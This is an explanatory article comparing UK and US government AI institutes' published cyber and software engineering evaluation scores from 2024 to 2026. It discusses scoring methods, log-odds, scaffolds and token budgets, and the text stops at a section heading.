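# How government AI institutes' cyber and software engineering results compare over time

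## The institutes, their tests and how scores are compared

Government AI institutes test advanced AI models for abilities relevant to national security, such as hacking. The UK and US institutes have each tested a series of models on hacking and software engineering tasks and published scores. Readers can use these scores to check how closely hacking skill has followed software engineering skill as models improved.

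### The two institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government research organisation that has tested leading models since November 2023. It had studied more than 30 of them by December 2025, when it released its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers give it access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send a model text and collect the replies. Sometimes AISI gets this access before the public release, and sometimes the version it tests has different safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) from the public one. AISI often cannot retrain the models and does not always build special tools around them, so it warns that it may underestimate what they can do at their best.

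Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was founded in 2023 and ran its first joint test with AISI in late 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It was then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its change of name to CAISI was announced in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's page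 for the centre now uses the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the evaluations it published from September 2025 to July 2026 carry the name CAISI.

Less of the American work is now public. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). All the model evaluations NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese models. An executive order of June 2026 also set up a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to models that cross the process's threshold for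 up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets them (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Public cyber scores for the newest American models therefore come mainly from the UK.

### Why a government would want the comparison

In spring 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it hacked about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had set the record weeks before. According to The Decoder, AISI saw the two results as a byproduct of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports more cautiously that if hacking skill is emerging in this way, further increases could follow quickly.

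If hacking skill rises with coding skill, a jump in public coding scores would be a sign that hacking skill has risen too. That would be useful because there are many public coding tests, whereas AISI keeps the details of its riskiest tasks secret to prevent misuse, so few outsiders could repeat its cyber results. It would also mean that a developer who builds a better programmer gets a better hacker, even without intending to. If the two skills don't rise together, hacking could improve quickly while coding scores barely changed, and a government would need to test each new model for hacking separately, preferably before release. The UK passes its findings to AI companies and national security partners, according to the government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), and those partners would want as much notice as possible.

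### A hacking task and a software task

Most of the cyber tests are capture the flag tasks, a type of game that security students and professionals also play against one another. The organiser hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a flaw in a program, website or cipher, and the player solves the task by exploiting the flaw to retrieve the string. In a beginner's version, the model might receive a note with every letter moved three places along the alphabet. This cipher is weak enough to undo by hand, and the decoded note reads "the flag is BLUE TEAPOT". The model submits the last two words and a program checks them, so no human has to judge the work.

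AISI's own tasks cover cryptography, web security, finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering (taking a finished program apart to learn how it works). Both institutes have also used Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. Co-author Jasper explains that Cybench's designers broke each task into intermediate steps so that evaluators can see how far a model got before it failed.

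A software task usually begins with a bug report. For example, a user might report that a calendar program gives February 2024 only 28 days. The model gets the report and the program's code, and has to find and fix the faulty leap-year rule. The evaluators then run tests that the model has not seen, to check that February 2024 now has 29 days and February 2023 still has 28. If every test passes, the model has solved the task. SWE-bench, an open-source benchmark that AISI has used, works this way with real bug reports from public projects. AISI also has its own software tasks, which it sorts by how long a human expert would need.

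Cyber and software engineering tasks both involve reading unfamiliar code, running commands, and noticing when something did not work and trying again, so their scores are probably at least somewhat related. But the scores can also diverge for reasons that have little to do with skill.

Refusals are one such reason. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study of models whose parameters anyone can download, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a cyber task, and that the testers then tried again. If a model keeps refusing, its cyber score falls but its software score does not, so it is useful to have versions with the safeguards removed.

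Public tests can also distort the comparison. Discussing a chemistry test in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of Scale AI said that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do better on them than their general ability warrants. A held-out benchmark, whose tasks nobody has published, avoids this. When a public software test is compared with a secret cyber suite, some of the gap between the scores may come from the fact that only one of the tests is public.

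### Success rates, scaffolds and token budgets

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so AISI gives it several attempts at each task. The Trends Report usually uses ten attempts per task, and the study of open-weight models uses five. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has a success rate of 0.3 on that task, and its overall success rate is the average of these rates over all the tasks.

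In the Trends Report, AISI gives the average a standard error, which estimates how far the average might move if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. AISI calculates it by dividing the standard deviation of the task rates (roughly, their typical distance from the average) by the square root of the number of tasks. With 70 tasks and a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√70, or about five percentage points in either direction. More attempts at each task would not reduce the standard error much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set.

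The score also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. On SWE-bench, UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the strongest model in a basic scaffold. The gap had narrowed by its latest tests. On cyber tasks, two weeks of concentrated work on one model's scaffold added nearly ten percentage points without any change to the model itself.

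Scores also depend on the token budget, the cap on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) AISI's cap for its historical comparisons is 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but it has also run its cyber tasks with 50 million. A run on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must complete a long chain of steps, can use 100 million. The effect of the budget depends on the scaffold. To reach a 25% success rate on AISI's development tasks, its best scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one used. A rise in published scores from one year to the next can therefore come partly from a better scaffold or a higher cap. If those changed for the cyber tests but not for the software tests, the two trends would diverge even if no model had improved more at hacking than at software engineering.

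### AISI's narrow cyber suite

UK AISI bases most of its cyber trends on its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks that each test one skill. The suite had 95 tasks when AISI tested GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, and 96 by the time of the open-weight study. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks, because changing the set would change the average score even if the models' abilities stayed the same. It grades each task by the experience a human would need to solve it.

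| Difficulty level | Human experience | Tasks in the 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little or no security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The Trends Report defines "apprentice" inconsistently. Its summary ties the level to less than one year of experience, while its glossary gives one to three years. The open-weight study repeats the glossary's figure, which is the safer one to use. The inconsistency doesn't affect the scores, but it changes how impressive an apprentice-level result sounds.

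The mix of difficulty levels matters more. The two lower levels hold 43 of the 70 tasks, so a model that solved all of those and nothing harder would score 61%. One that solved everything below expert level would score 89%. Beyond that point the overall average can rise only a little, and further progress has to be measured on the eight expert tasks. With the same invented standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error for the expert level alone is about 14 percentage points, so a ten-point rise between models could easily be luck.

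AISI has also estimated how long a human expert would take to complete each narrow task. These estimates let it calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability. In 2026, CAISI instead used a latent capability score, a single number that it infers from which tasks a model solves and how hard they are.

### Log-odds and correlation

Percentages are awkward to compare when two sets of scores start from different places. Take an invented model that goes from 5% to 10% on cyber tasks and from 50% to 55% on software tasks. Each gain is five points, yet the model now solves twice as many cyber tasks and only a tenth more software tasks. Log-odds put such gains on a fairer footing. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

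log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

At 50% the log-odds are 0. The software gain, from 50% to 55%, raises the log-odds by 0.20. The cyber gain, from 5% to 10%, raises them by 0.75, which is equivalent to the software score rising from 50% to about 68%. The scale is symmetrical, so a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the failures, also adds 0.75. The scale can't be used at exactly 0% or 100%, where the log-odds are infinite, and close to those ends a single extra success can change the log-odds a lot.

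The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores lie on a straight line. It runs from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. For models with software scores x and cyber scores y, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

If four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80% on software and, in the same order, 10, 30, 40 and 60% on cyber, then r is 0.99. If the same cyber scores are reordered to 30, 10, 60 and 40%, r drops to 0.50. The cyber scores are lower than the software scores on average in both cases, but that doesn't affect r, which measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together across the models.

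Some writers give R² instead, which in a simple comparison of two sets of scores is the square of r. UK AISI found an R² of 0.097 between models' general capability and their resistance to attacks on their safeguards. That makes r about 0.3 in size, and AISI called the relation minimal. Correlations from small samples need even more caution, because with only seven models, two unrelated sets of scores will produce an r above 0.75 or below −0.75 about one time in twenty.

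Two scores can also have a high r simply because both rise over time. A child's height and the price of bread both go up year after year, so over ten years they will correlate strongly though neither affects the other. Newer AI models likewise tend to score higher on almost everything. There would be better evidence of a link if, among models released at about the same time, those with higher software engineering scores also had higher cyber scores, or if an unusually large jump in one score came with an unusually large jump in the other.

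## Joint tests by several institutes in 2024 and 2025

By April 2024, UK AISI was testing public models on its own for hacking and autonomous work, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Its first joint test with CAISI (then US AISI) came in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December the two institutes published a second, on OpenAI's o1. Both times they had access to the model before its release, and each institute ran its own hacking and software engineering tests on it and on several older models for comparison.

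All of these models are weak by today's standards. But they came out within six months of one another, so differences in release date can't explain much of any link between their scores.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. CAISI used the 40 public tasks of Cybench and stopped each attempt after 100 messages. Both gave the models ten attempts at each task and reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. Pass@10 is usually higher than the success rate, the share of all attempts that succeed.

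The software tests had less in common. AISI set small jobs, such as repairing a faulty server or fixing bugs in a code library, and averaged the success rates across six families of similar tasks. CAISI took nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which the model must improve a machine learning program, for example one that identifies sea life in underwater photographs. A simple starting solution scores 0% and the best human result scores 100%, so the score measures how good the solution is rather than how often the model succeeds.

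US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give these results, in percent, with one standard error where they calculated it:

| Test, November 2024 | Upgraded Sonnet | Earlier Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber, technical non-expert (29 tasks, Pass@10) | 90 | 82 | – | 52 |
| AISI cyber, apprentice (14 tasks, Pass@10) | 36 | 29 | – | 0 |
| CAISI Cybench (40 tasks, success rate) | 26.5 ± 6.6 | 25.3 ± 6.4 | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 19.0 ± 5.4 |
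| AISI software (6 families, success rate) | 66 | 64 | – | 48 |
| CAISI MLAgentBench (9 tasks, average score) | 57.3 ± 7.3 | 46.2 ± 5.3 | – | 34.4 ± 5.5 |

The GPT-4o figure in the last row is the average of its nine task scores. The published total is 22.5%, which doesn't match them.

Most of the differences between the two Sonnets are too small to be meaningful. At apprentice level, the upgraded model solved five of the 14 tasks and the earlier one solved four. On Cybench, the upgraded model's Pass@10 was 32.5%, against 35% for the best reference model, again a difference of one task. The two-point gap in AISI's software results is much smaller than its standard error, which is about 12 points because there were only six task families and their success rates ranged from 20% to 95%. The largest gap, 11 points on MLAgentBench, has a standard error of about nine points, and CAISI did not consider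 it statistically significant.

GPT-4o, however, did lag behind. It solved barely half of the non-expert hacking tasks, and the choice of tasks can't explain a gap as large as 38 points. The scaffolds may have contributed, though, because both institutes had tuned theirs mainly for the two Sonnets. That could have lowered GPT-4o's scores on both hacking and software tasks, making the two skills look more closely linked than they are.

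AISI also checked whether the upgraded Sonnet did better on public tasks, which it might have seen in training, than on private ones. It did slightly better, but AISI thought the comparison too uncertain to show much, since the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways.

### OpenAI's o1

The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their scaffolds to help it recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. They also ran the older models again. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give these scores:

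| Test, December 2024 | Upgraded Sonnet | Earlier Sonnet | o1 | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber, technical non-expert (Pass@10) | 90 | – | 79 | – | – |
| AISI cyber, apprentice (13 tasks, Pass@10) | 46 | – | 36 or 46 | – | – |
| CAISI Cybench (40 tasks, Pass@10) | 35.0 ± 7.6 | 32.5 ± 7.6 | 45.0 ± 8.0 | 35.0 ± 7.6 | 27.5 ± 7.1 |
| CAISI Cybench (40 tasks, success rate) | 29.8 ± 6.9 | 26.2 ± 6.5 | 34.5 ± 7.1 | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 21.0 ± 5.8 |
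| AISI software (7 families, success rate) | 67 | 55 | 50 | 58 | – |
| CAISI MLAgentBench (8 tasks, average score) | 48.6 ± 6.1 | 30.0 ± 7.0 | 47.7 ± 4.0 | 48.7 ± 6.9 | 23.6 ± 5.3 |

AISI published software averages only for o1 and the upgraded Sonnet. The other two averages were calculated in the same way from AISI's scores for the seven families.

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 tasks at least once and the upgraded Sonnet solved 14. The models attempted the same tasks, so it is fairer to compare them task by task than by their overall scores, where standard errors of about eight points each make the lead look negligible. o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of the others did. It therefore beat the upgraded Sonnet on four tasks and lost to it on none. If two equally good models differed on four tasks, one of them would win all four one time in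 eight, so I would call the lead suggestive at best.

No model solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

In AISI's hacking tests, by contrast, o1 scored below the upgraded Sonnet at non-expert level. o1's apprentice-level score is unclear, because the report's summary gives 46%, while its results section and the web summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, give 36%, which isn't a whole number of tasks out of 13. In any case, AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best reference models. The institutes' results may differ because they chose different tasks. Cryptography accounts for 15 of Cybench's 40 tasks, whereas AISI's list of cyber skills had no separate category for it.

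On AISI's software tasks, the upgraded Sonnet beat o1 in six of the seven families. Much of its 17-point lead comes from one family in which some of the tools may be broken and the model has to notice. o1 succeeded there 24% of the time and Sonnet 72%, quite possibly because of o1's trouble with tools. Without that family, o1 averages 54% and Sonnet 66%. The gap also narrows under Pass@10, which AISI uses for its headline hacking figures, while its headline software figures use the success rate. By Pass@10, o1 scored 87% on software and the upgraded Sonnet 93%.

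Scores also varied widely between repeat runs of the same model. The earlier Sonnet's score on MLAgentBench fell from 46% in November to 30% in December. The December results leave out one of the nine tasks, but dropping it from the November results too only lowers that score to 44%. A more likely cause is that CAISI replaced November's limit of ten hours per attempt with a limit of two hours of tool time in December. On AISI's apprentice tasks, the upgraded Sonnet went from 36% to 46%. These shifts are as large as most of the gaps between models.

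### Whether hacking scores followed software scores

CAISI's December results allow the cleanest comparison because CAISI ran all five models on both tests under the same limits. The upgraded Sonnet scored 19 points higher than the earlier version on the software test, and its Cybench success rate was 4 points higher. o1 scored 1 point lower than o1-preview on the software test, but its Cybench success rate was 9 points higher.

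The institutes also disagreed on whether the upgraded Sonnet had improved more at software or hacking. In November, CAISI's scores showed a gain of 11 points on software and 1 on hacking, while AISI's showed 2 on software and 7 or 8 on hacking. Nearly all of these gains are within the error bars, so the disagreement could be due to chance. It could also be due to differences between the tests, since improving a machine learning program and repairing a server are rather different tasks.

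Across CAISI's five models in December, the correlation between the MLAgentBench score and the Cybench success rate is 0.74. With only five models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The figure also depends heavily on GPT-4o, which came last on both tests, and drops to 0.43 without it. These results are compatible with anything from a strong link between the two skills to hardly any link.

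### The international exercise on testing agents

Other governments' institutes have taken part in cyber testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, using general benchmarks such as one for multilingual ability, according to NIST. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Neither exercise covered hacking or software engineering.

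The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps alone. The network published the results in July 2025. One half of the exercise covered cyber, and the other tested whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Neither half tested software engineering. AISI led the cyber half and ran the tests with Australia and the European Union's AI Office, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. Singapore, Japan and France worked only on the other half. The US did not participate, although the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

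Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the cyber tests in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The testers wanted to learn how settings change scores, not to rank models, so they call the two open-weight models only Model E and Model F. Each model made ten attempts, of up to 2.5 million tokens each, at the Cybench tasks and at 79 capture the flag tasks from InterCode, another public benchmark. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

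The choice of benchmark affected success rates most. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded on 67.5% of attempts at InterCode and 10.5% at Cybench, while Model F succeeded on 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. A success rate therefore means little without the name of the benchmark.

Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average InterCode score by 39% but hardly changed Model F's. (The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the error.) Model F's scores probably held steady because its other settings ruled out unlikely words at every temperature. Using the same temperature for all models can therefore put some at a disadvantage.

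Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had hit the lower cap in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The model spent much of its budget repeating itself. Seah and colleagues caution that the result of doubling the budget may not hold for more capable models.

Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half of the InterCode tasks (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F). For tasks like these, Pass@10 is much higher than the success rate, so comparing one model's Pass@10 with another's success rate would be misleading.

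Changing the instructions or removing one of the main tools had no significant effect. When the testers removed the Python tool, for example, the models ran Python through the command line, though they used far more tokens.

Faults in the tests caused some of the models' failures. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One InterCode task gave the wrong name for a file, which alone caused four failures in ten attempts. Most of the affected tasks could still be solved another way, so a stronger model would lose fewer points to such faults. Part of a rise in cyber scores between two generations of models could therefore come from the newer model's ability to work around a broken test.

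## The UK Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025

The joint tests of 2024 covered too short a period to show a trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Trends Report of December 2025 covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025. Before its release, AISI had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

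### How AISI drew its trend lines

UK AISI plotted each model's success rate, normally averaged over ten attempts per task, against its release date, and drew a line showing the best score so far. If three successive models scored 20%, 15% and 30%, the line would stay at 20% at the second model's release and rise to 30% at the third's.

A line like this shows what the best available AI could do at a given date. It is less useful for comparing two skills because it can never go down. If a new model codes better than its predecessors but hacks worse, the software line rises and the cyber line stays flat, which hides the drop in hacking skill.

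AISI does not name the models because it wanted to show broad trends, not rank products or companies. It dates each model by its first release, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later version. If those versions were better than the originals, the early scores are too high and progress looks slower than it was.

The Trends Report doesn't give the number of tasks behind its hacking or software scores, though the number for hacking may be about 70. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an October 2025 study of nine unnamed models, used 71 capture the flag tasks ranging from novice to expert, with ten attempts at each. That is very close to the 70-task subset that AISI later used for its historical comparisons.

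### Hacking scores by difficulty level

AISI published more figures for apprentice-level cyber tasks than for any of the other three difficulty levels. The best models succeeded on under 9% of attempts at these tasks in late 2023 and just over 10% in early 2024. Models first averaged above 20% in the last quarter of 2024, and the best had reached 50% by the third quarter of 2025.

At least 30 points of that rise therefore came from models released in or after the last quarter of 2024. At about the same time, developers were releasing reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step. UK AISI thinks better reasoning and better scaffolds probably reinforced each other. Models first averaged above 20% on non-expert tasks in the last quarter of 2022, two years before they did so on apprentice-level tasks.

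The first success on an expert-level task came in the second quarter of 2025. This is an important milestone, but a model can reach it with a very low average score on expert tasks. If there were eight expert tasks, as in the 70-task subset, a single success in ten attempts at one of them would give an expert average of 1.25%. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience", although the expert level starts at ten years.

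UK AISI also tried models on a cyber range with nine flags and published results for the first three, each tested in isolation. It rated the first flag at non-expert level and the next two at apprentice level. Models were improving on the first, but their success rates on the second and third remained low. Although two flags are a tiny sample, those low rates are a reason not to read "50% on apprentice tasks" as "half as good as an apprentice". An apprentice at work has to find a way around an unfamiliar network, which a self-contained puzzle does not require.

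### Software scores by task length

The software tasks come from AISI's autonomy evaluations, which test for the skills a model would need to do AI research or copy itself to other computers without help. AISI calls the tasks "well-scoped", meaning each has a clear goal and clear limits. It sorted them into three bands, based on experts' estimates of how long each task would take a human expert: 15 seconds to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and longer than an hour.

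In the longest band, the best models' success rate rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to 42% by mid-2025, which AISI rounds to "over 40%" in its text. Scores in the two shorter bands also rose a lot after 2022, but AISI gives no figures for them.

The longest band, "longer than an hour", has no upper limit, so it includes both 70-minute and two-day jobs. A model could reach 42% by solving mostly the shorter ones. The figure therefore does not mean that models could finish 42% of the jobs a programmer might take on in a week.

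These are the published figures for apprentice-level hacking and for the longest software tasks:

| Models released | Cyber, apprentice level | Software, longer than an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | under 9% | under 5% |
| Early 2024 | just over 10% | – |
| Last quarter of 2024 | first above 20% | – |
| Mid-2025 | – | 42% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 50% | – |

Hacking scores rose quickly from late 2024 onwards. Without a software figure for 2024, we can compare only the start and end of the two series, so we can't tell whether software scores sped up at the same time.

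### The two series in log-odds

Whether hacking or software engineering improved more depends on the measure. The hacking score rose by more percentage points (41, from 9% to 50%) than the software score (35, from 5% to 40%), but the software score grew by a larger factor (eight, compared with less than six). Odds are a better basis for comparison, for the reasons given in the first section. AISI publishes no such comparison, so the calculation below is this reference's own, based on AISI's rounded bounds.

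Software: (0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) = 12.7

Cyber: (0.50 / 0.50) ÷ (0.09 / 0.91) = 10.1

The odds of success rose by a factor of about 12.7 for software and about 10 for hacking, which are gains of 2.54 and 2.31 in log-odds. The difference of 0.23 is small. If hacking had matched the software gain, the score on apprentice-level tasks would have ended at 56% instead of 50%.

The inputs are too rough to support a ranking. "Under 5%" could mean 4.9% or 3%. If software started at 3% and ended at the more exact 42%, its odds multiplied by 23. The hacking bound is probably tighter, since "under 9%" most likely means between 8% and 9%, and starting from 8% would only raise the multiplier from 10.1 to 11.5.

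The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. AISI's 70-task subset has 25 apprentice tasks. With the same invented standard deviation of 0.4 as before, the standard error on the final score of 50% is eight percentage points. Scores one standard error lower and higher, 42% and 58%, would give multipliers of 7.3 and 14.0, a range that includes the software figure of 12.7. The periods also differ slightly, because the software series ends in mid-2025, a few months before the hacking series.

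Cyber and software engineering skills improved at a broadly similar pace over roughly two years, and the figures give no good basis for saying which improved faster.

### What the comparison cannot show

AISI sorted the hacking tasks by the experience a person would need and the software tasks by how long they would take, which are different kinds of difficulty. A veteran might spot a flaw in a cipher within twenty minutes that a beginner would never find, while tidying up a large, messy program might take anyone three hours but require little expertise. The result would probably have been different if AISI had published the practitioner level in as much detail as the apprentice level, or had set the software threshold at two hours.

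AISI used time estimates for its cyber tasks to calculate that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. But it did not publish a success rate for cyber tasks that take longer than an hour, which is the figure needed for a comparison with the 42%.

The spread of difficulty within each task set matters too. If ten tasks are all about equally hard, a model slightly too weak for them fails nearly all ten and a slightly better model passes nearly all ten, so a small gain in skill produces a large gain in log-odds. If the ten tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, the same gain in skill might add only one success. Similar multipliers on two task sets therefore may not mean similar gains in skill.

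The Trends Report doesn't name the models, so nobody outside AISI can match a model's hacking score to its software score. The model that was best at hacking in mid-2025 may not have been the best at programming. Calculating a correlation coefficient requires pairs of scores from the same models, which the report doesn't provide.

A later paper by AISI staff, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), does name its models. It reports new results for six models on two software benchmarks and uses earlier hacking results for ten. Four models appear in both groups: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But the paper uses the hacking results only to show how scores grow with the token budget, because AISI had not collected them under the same controlled conditions as the software results.

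Scores rose on almost everything that AISI tested during these years. Models scored about 40% lower than people with PhDs on its open-ended biology questions in 2022 and about 60% higher in 2025. The best success rate on a set of self-replication tasks, such as obtaining computing power, rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The self-replication tasks overlap with programming, but the biology questions hardly do, so general improvement in the models could explain why hacking and software scores rose together.

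### The scaffold experiments

UK AISI improved one model's performance on cyber tasks by 9.8 percentage points by making three changes to its scaffold. The team rewrote the standing instructions that the model receives at the start, upgraded the tool it uses to run commands, and reorganised the agent to handle long tasks better. They then gave the model 15 attempts at each task in the new scaffold and ten in their previous best one, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The new scaffold also needed fewer tokens. If the old one took 2 million to reach a success rate of 25%, the new one would have taken about 260,000.

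AISI is inconsistent about which tasks it used to measure this gain. The main text says that performance rose on the development set, while the chart's caption refers to the cyber task set and says that AISI did the tuning on a separate development set. If AISI measured the gain on the tasks it used for tuning, the reported gain is probably too high, because AISI would have fixed the problems that came up in those particular tasks.

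For software engineering, AISI used SWE-bench to compare the strongest model at each date, run in a simple scaffold, with the best agent that outside developers had built by then. In the simple scaffold, called ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. The gap between the two peaked at almost 40% in late 2024. For much of the period, a new model in ReAct scored lower than the best agent built on the previous generation of models, so a good scaffold raised scores more than a new generation of models did.

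"Almost 40%" could mean either percentage points, the unit AISI uses for the hacking experiment, or a relative increase. From a hypothetical score of 30%, a relative increase of 40% would give 42%, while an increase of 40 points would give 70%, a gain more than three times as large in log-odds. It is therefore risky to conclude from the two scaffold findings that scaffolds help with software four times as much as with hacking.

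AISI could not tell why the gap later narrowed. Better models may need less help from a scaffold, scores may have come too close to the benchmark's ceiling for a good scaffold to add much, or outside developers may not yet have had time to build scaffolds for the newest models.

Later evidence on this is mixed. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, compared its general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no significant difference for either model tested. METR randomly resampled its data many times to see how far chance could explain the results. Claude Code beat the simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of these samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5%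 with GPT-5.

METR suggests that the commercial tools did no better partly because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although the run had no user. METR's finding fairly directly supports convergence, at least for Opus 4.5, because ReAct is also the simple scaffold in AISI's comparison.

Other researchers still find that the scaffold has a sizeable effect on results for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark with 500 human-checked problems. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own AI benchmarks, reports that changing the scaffold alone shifts results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports differences of up to eight percentage points in success rate for the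 same model, most of which could be due to chance. It also found that one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. That fits AISI's result for hacking, where the better scaffold reduced token use far more than it increased the success rate.

### What scaffolds mean for comparing the two series

AISI does not say which scaffold produced each score in its two series, so part of the rise in either one may come from better scaffolds.

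That part could be large enough to reverse the order of the hacking and software series. If the improved hacking scaffold raised a model's success rate from 25% to 34.8%, the odds of success would multiply by 1.6, a gain of 0.47 in log-odds. This is twice the gap of 0.23 between the two series, so a single scaffold upgrade on one side would be enough.

On SWE-bench, the gap between the simple scaffold and the best agents shrank after 2024, so scores in the simple scaffold must have risen faster than those of the best agents. The measured rate of progress in software therefore depends on which scores are used. A fair comparison of hacking and software would use a simple scaffold for both or the best agents for both. The second would be hard to arrange, because many companies compete to build good coding agents, while one team built the improved hacking scaffold with two weeks' work.

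### Token budgets

Token budgets cause a similar problem. In 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests, while older models gained less. Because the Trends Report stops at October 2025, a low cap probably reduced its models' scores less than it would reduce those of later models.

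Software scores also rise with the token budget. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. But the benefit depends on the test. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback on whether an answer was correct mattered particularly on SWE-Bench Pro, because it helped models decide whether to keep searching. Models always received this feedback in the hacking runs the researchers drew on. They recommend comparing models at equal budgets and under the same rules, which would also apply to comparing skills.

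A tight token cap may also have lowered the Trends Report's software scores more than its cyber scores. The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so a cap of a few million cuts off long tasks first. Every task in the software series takes longer than an hour, whereas the cyber series is sorted by experience level, which doesn't exclude short tasks. If AISI applied a cap of 2.5 million tokens to both series, it probably understated the software scores more, but it does not give the cap for the software series.

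### The limitations AISI states

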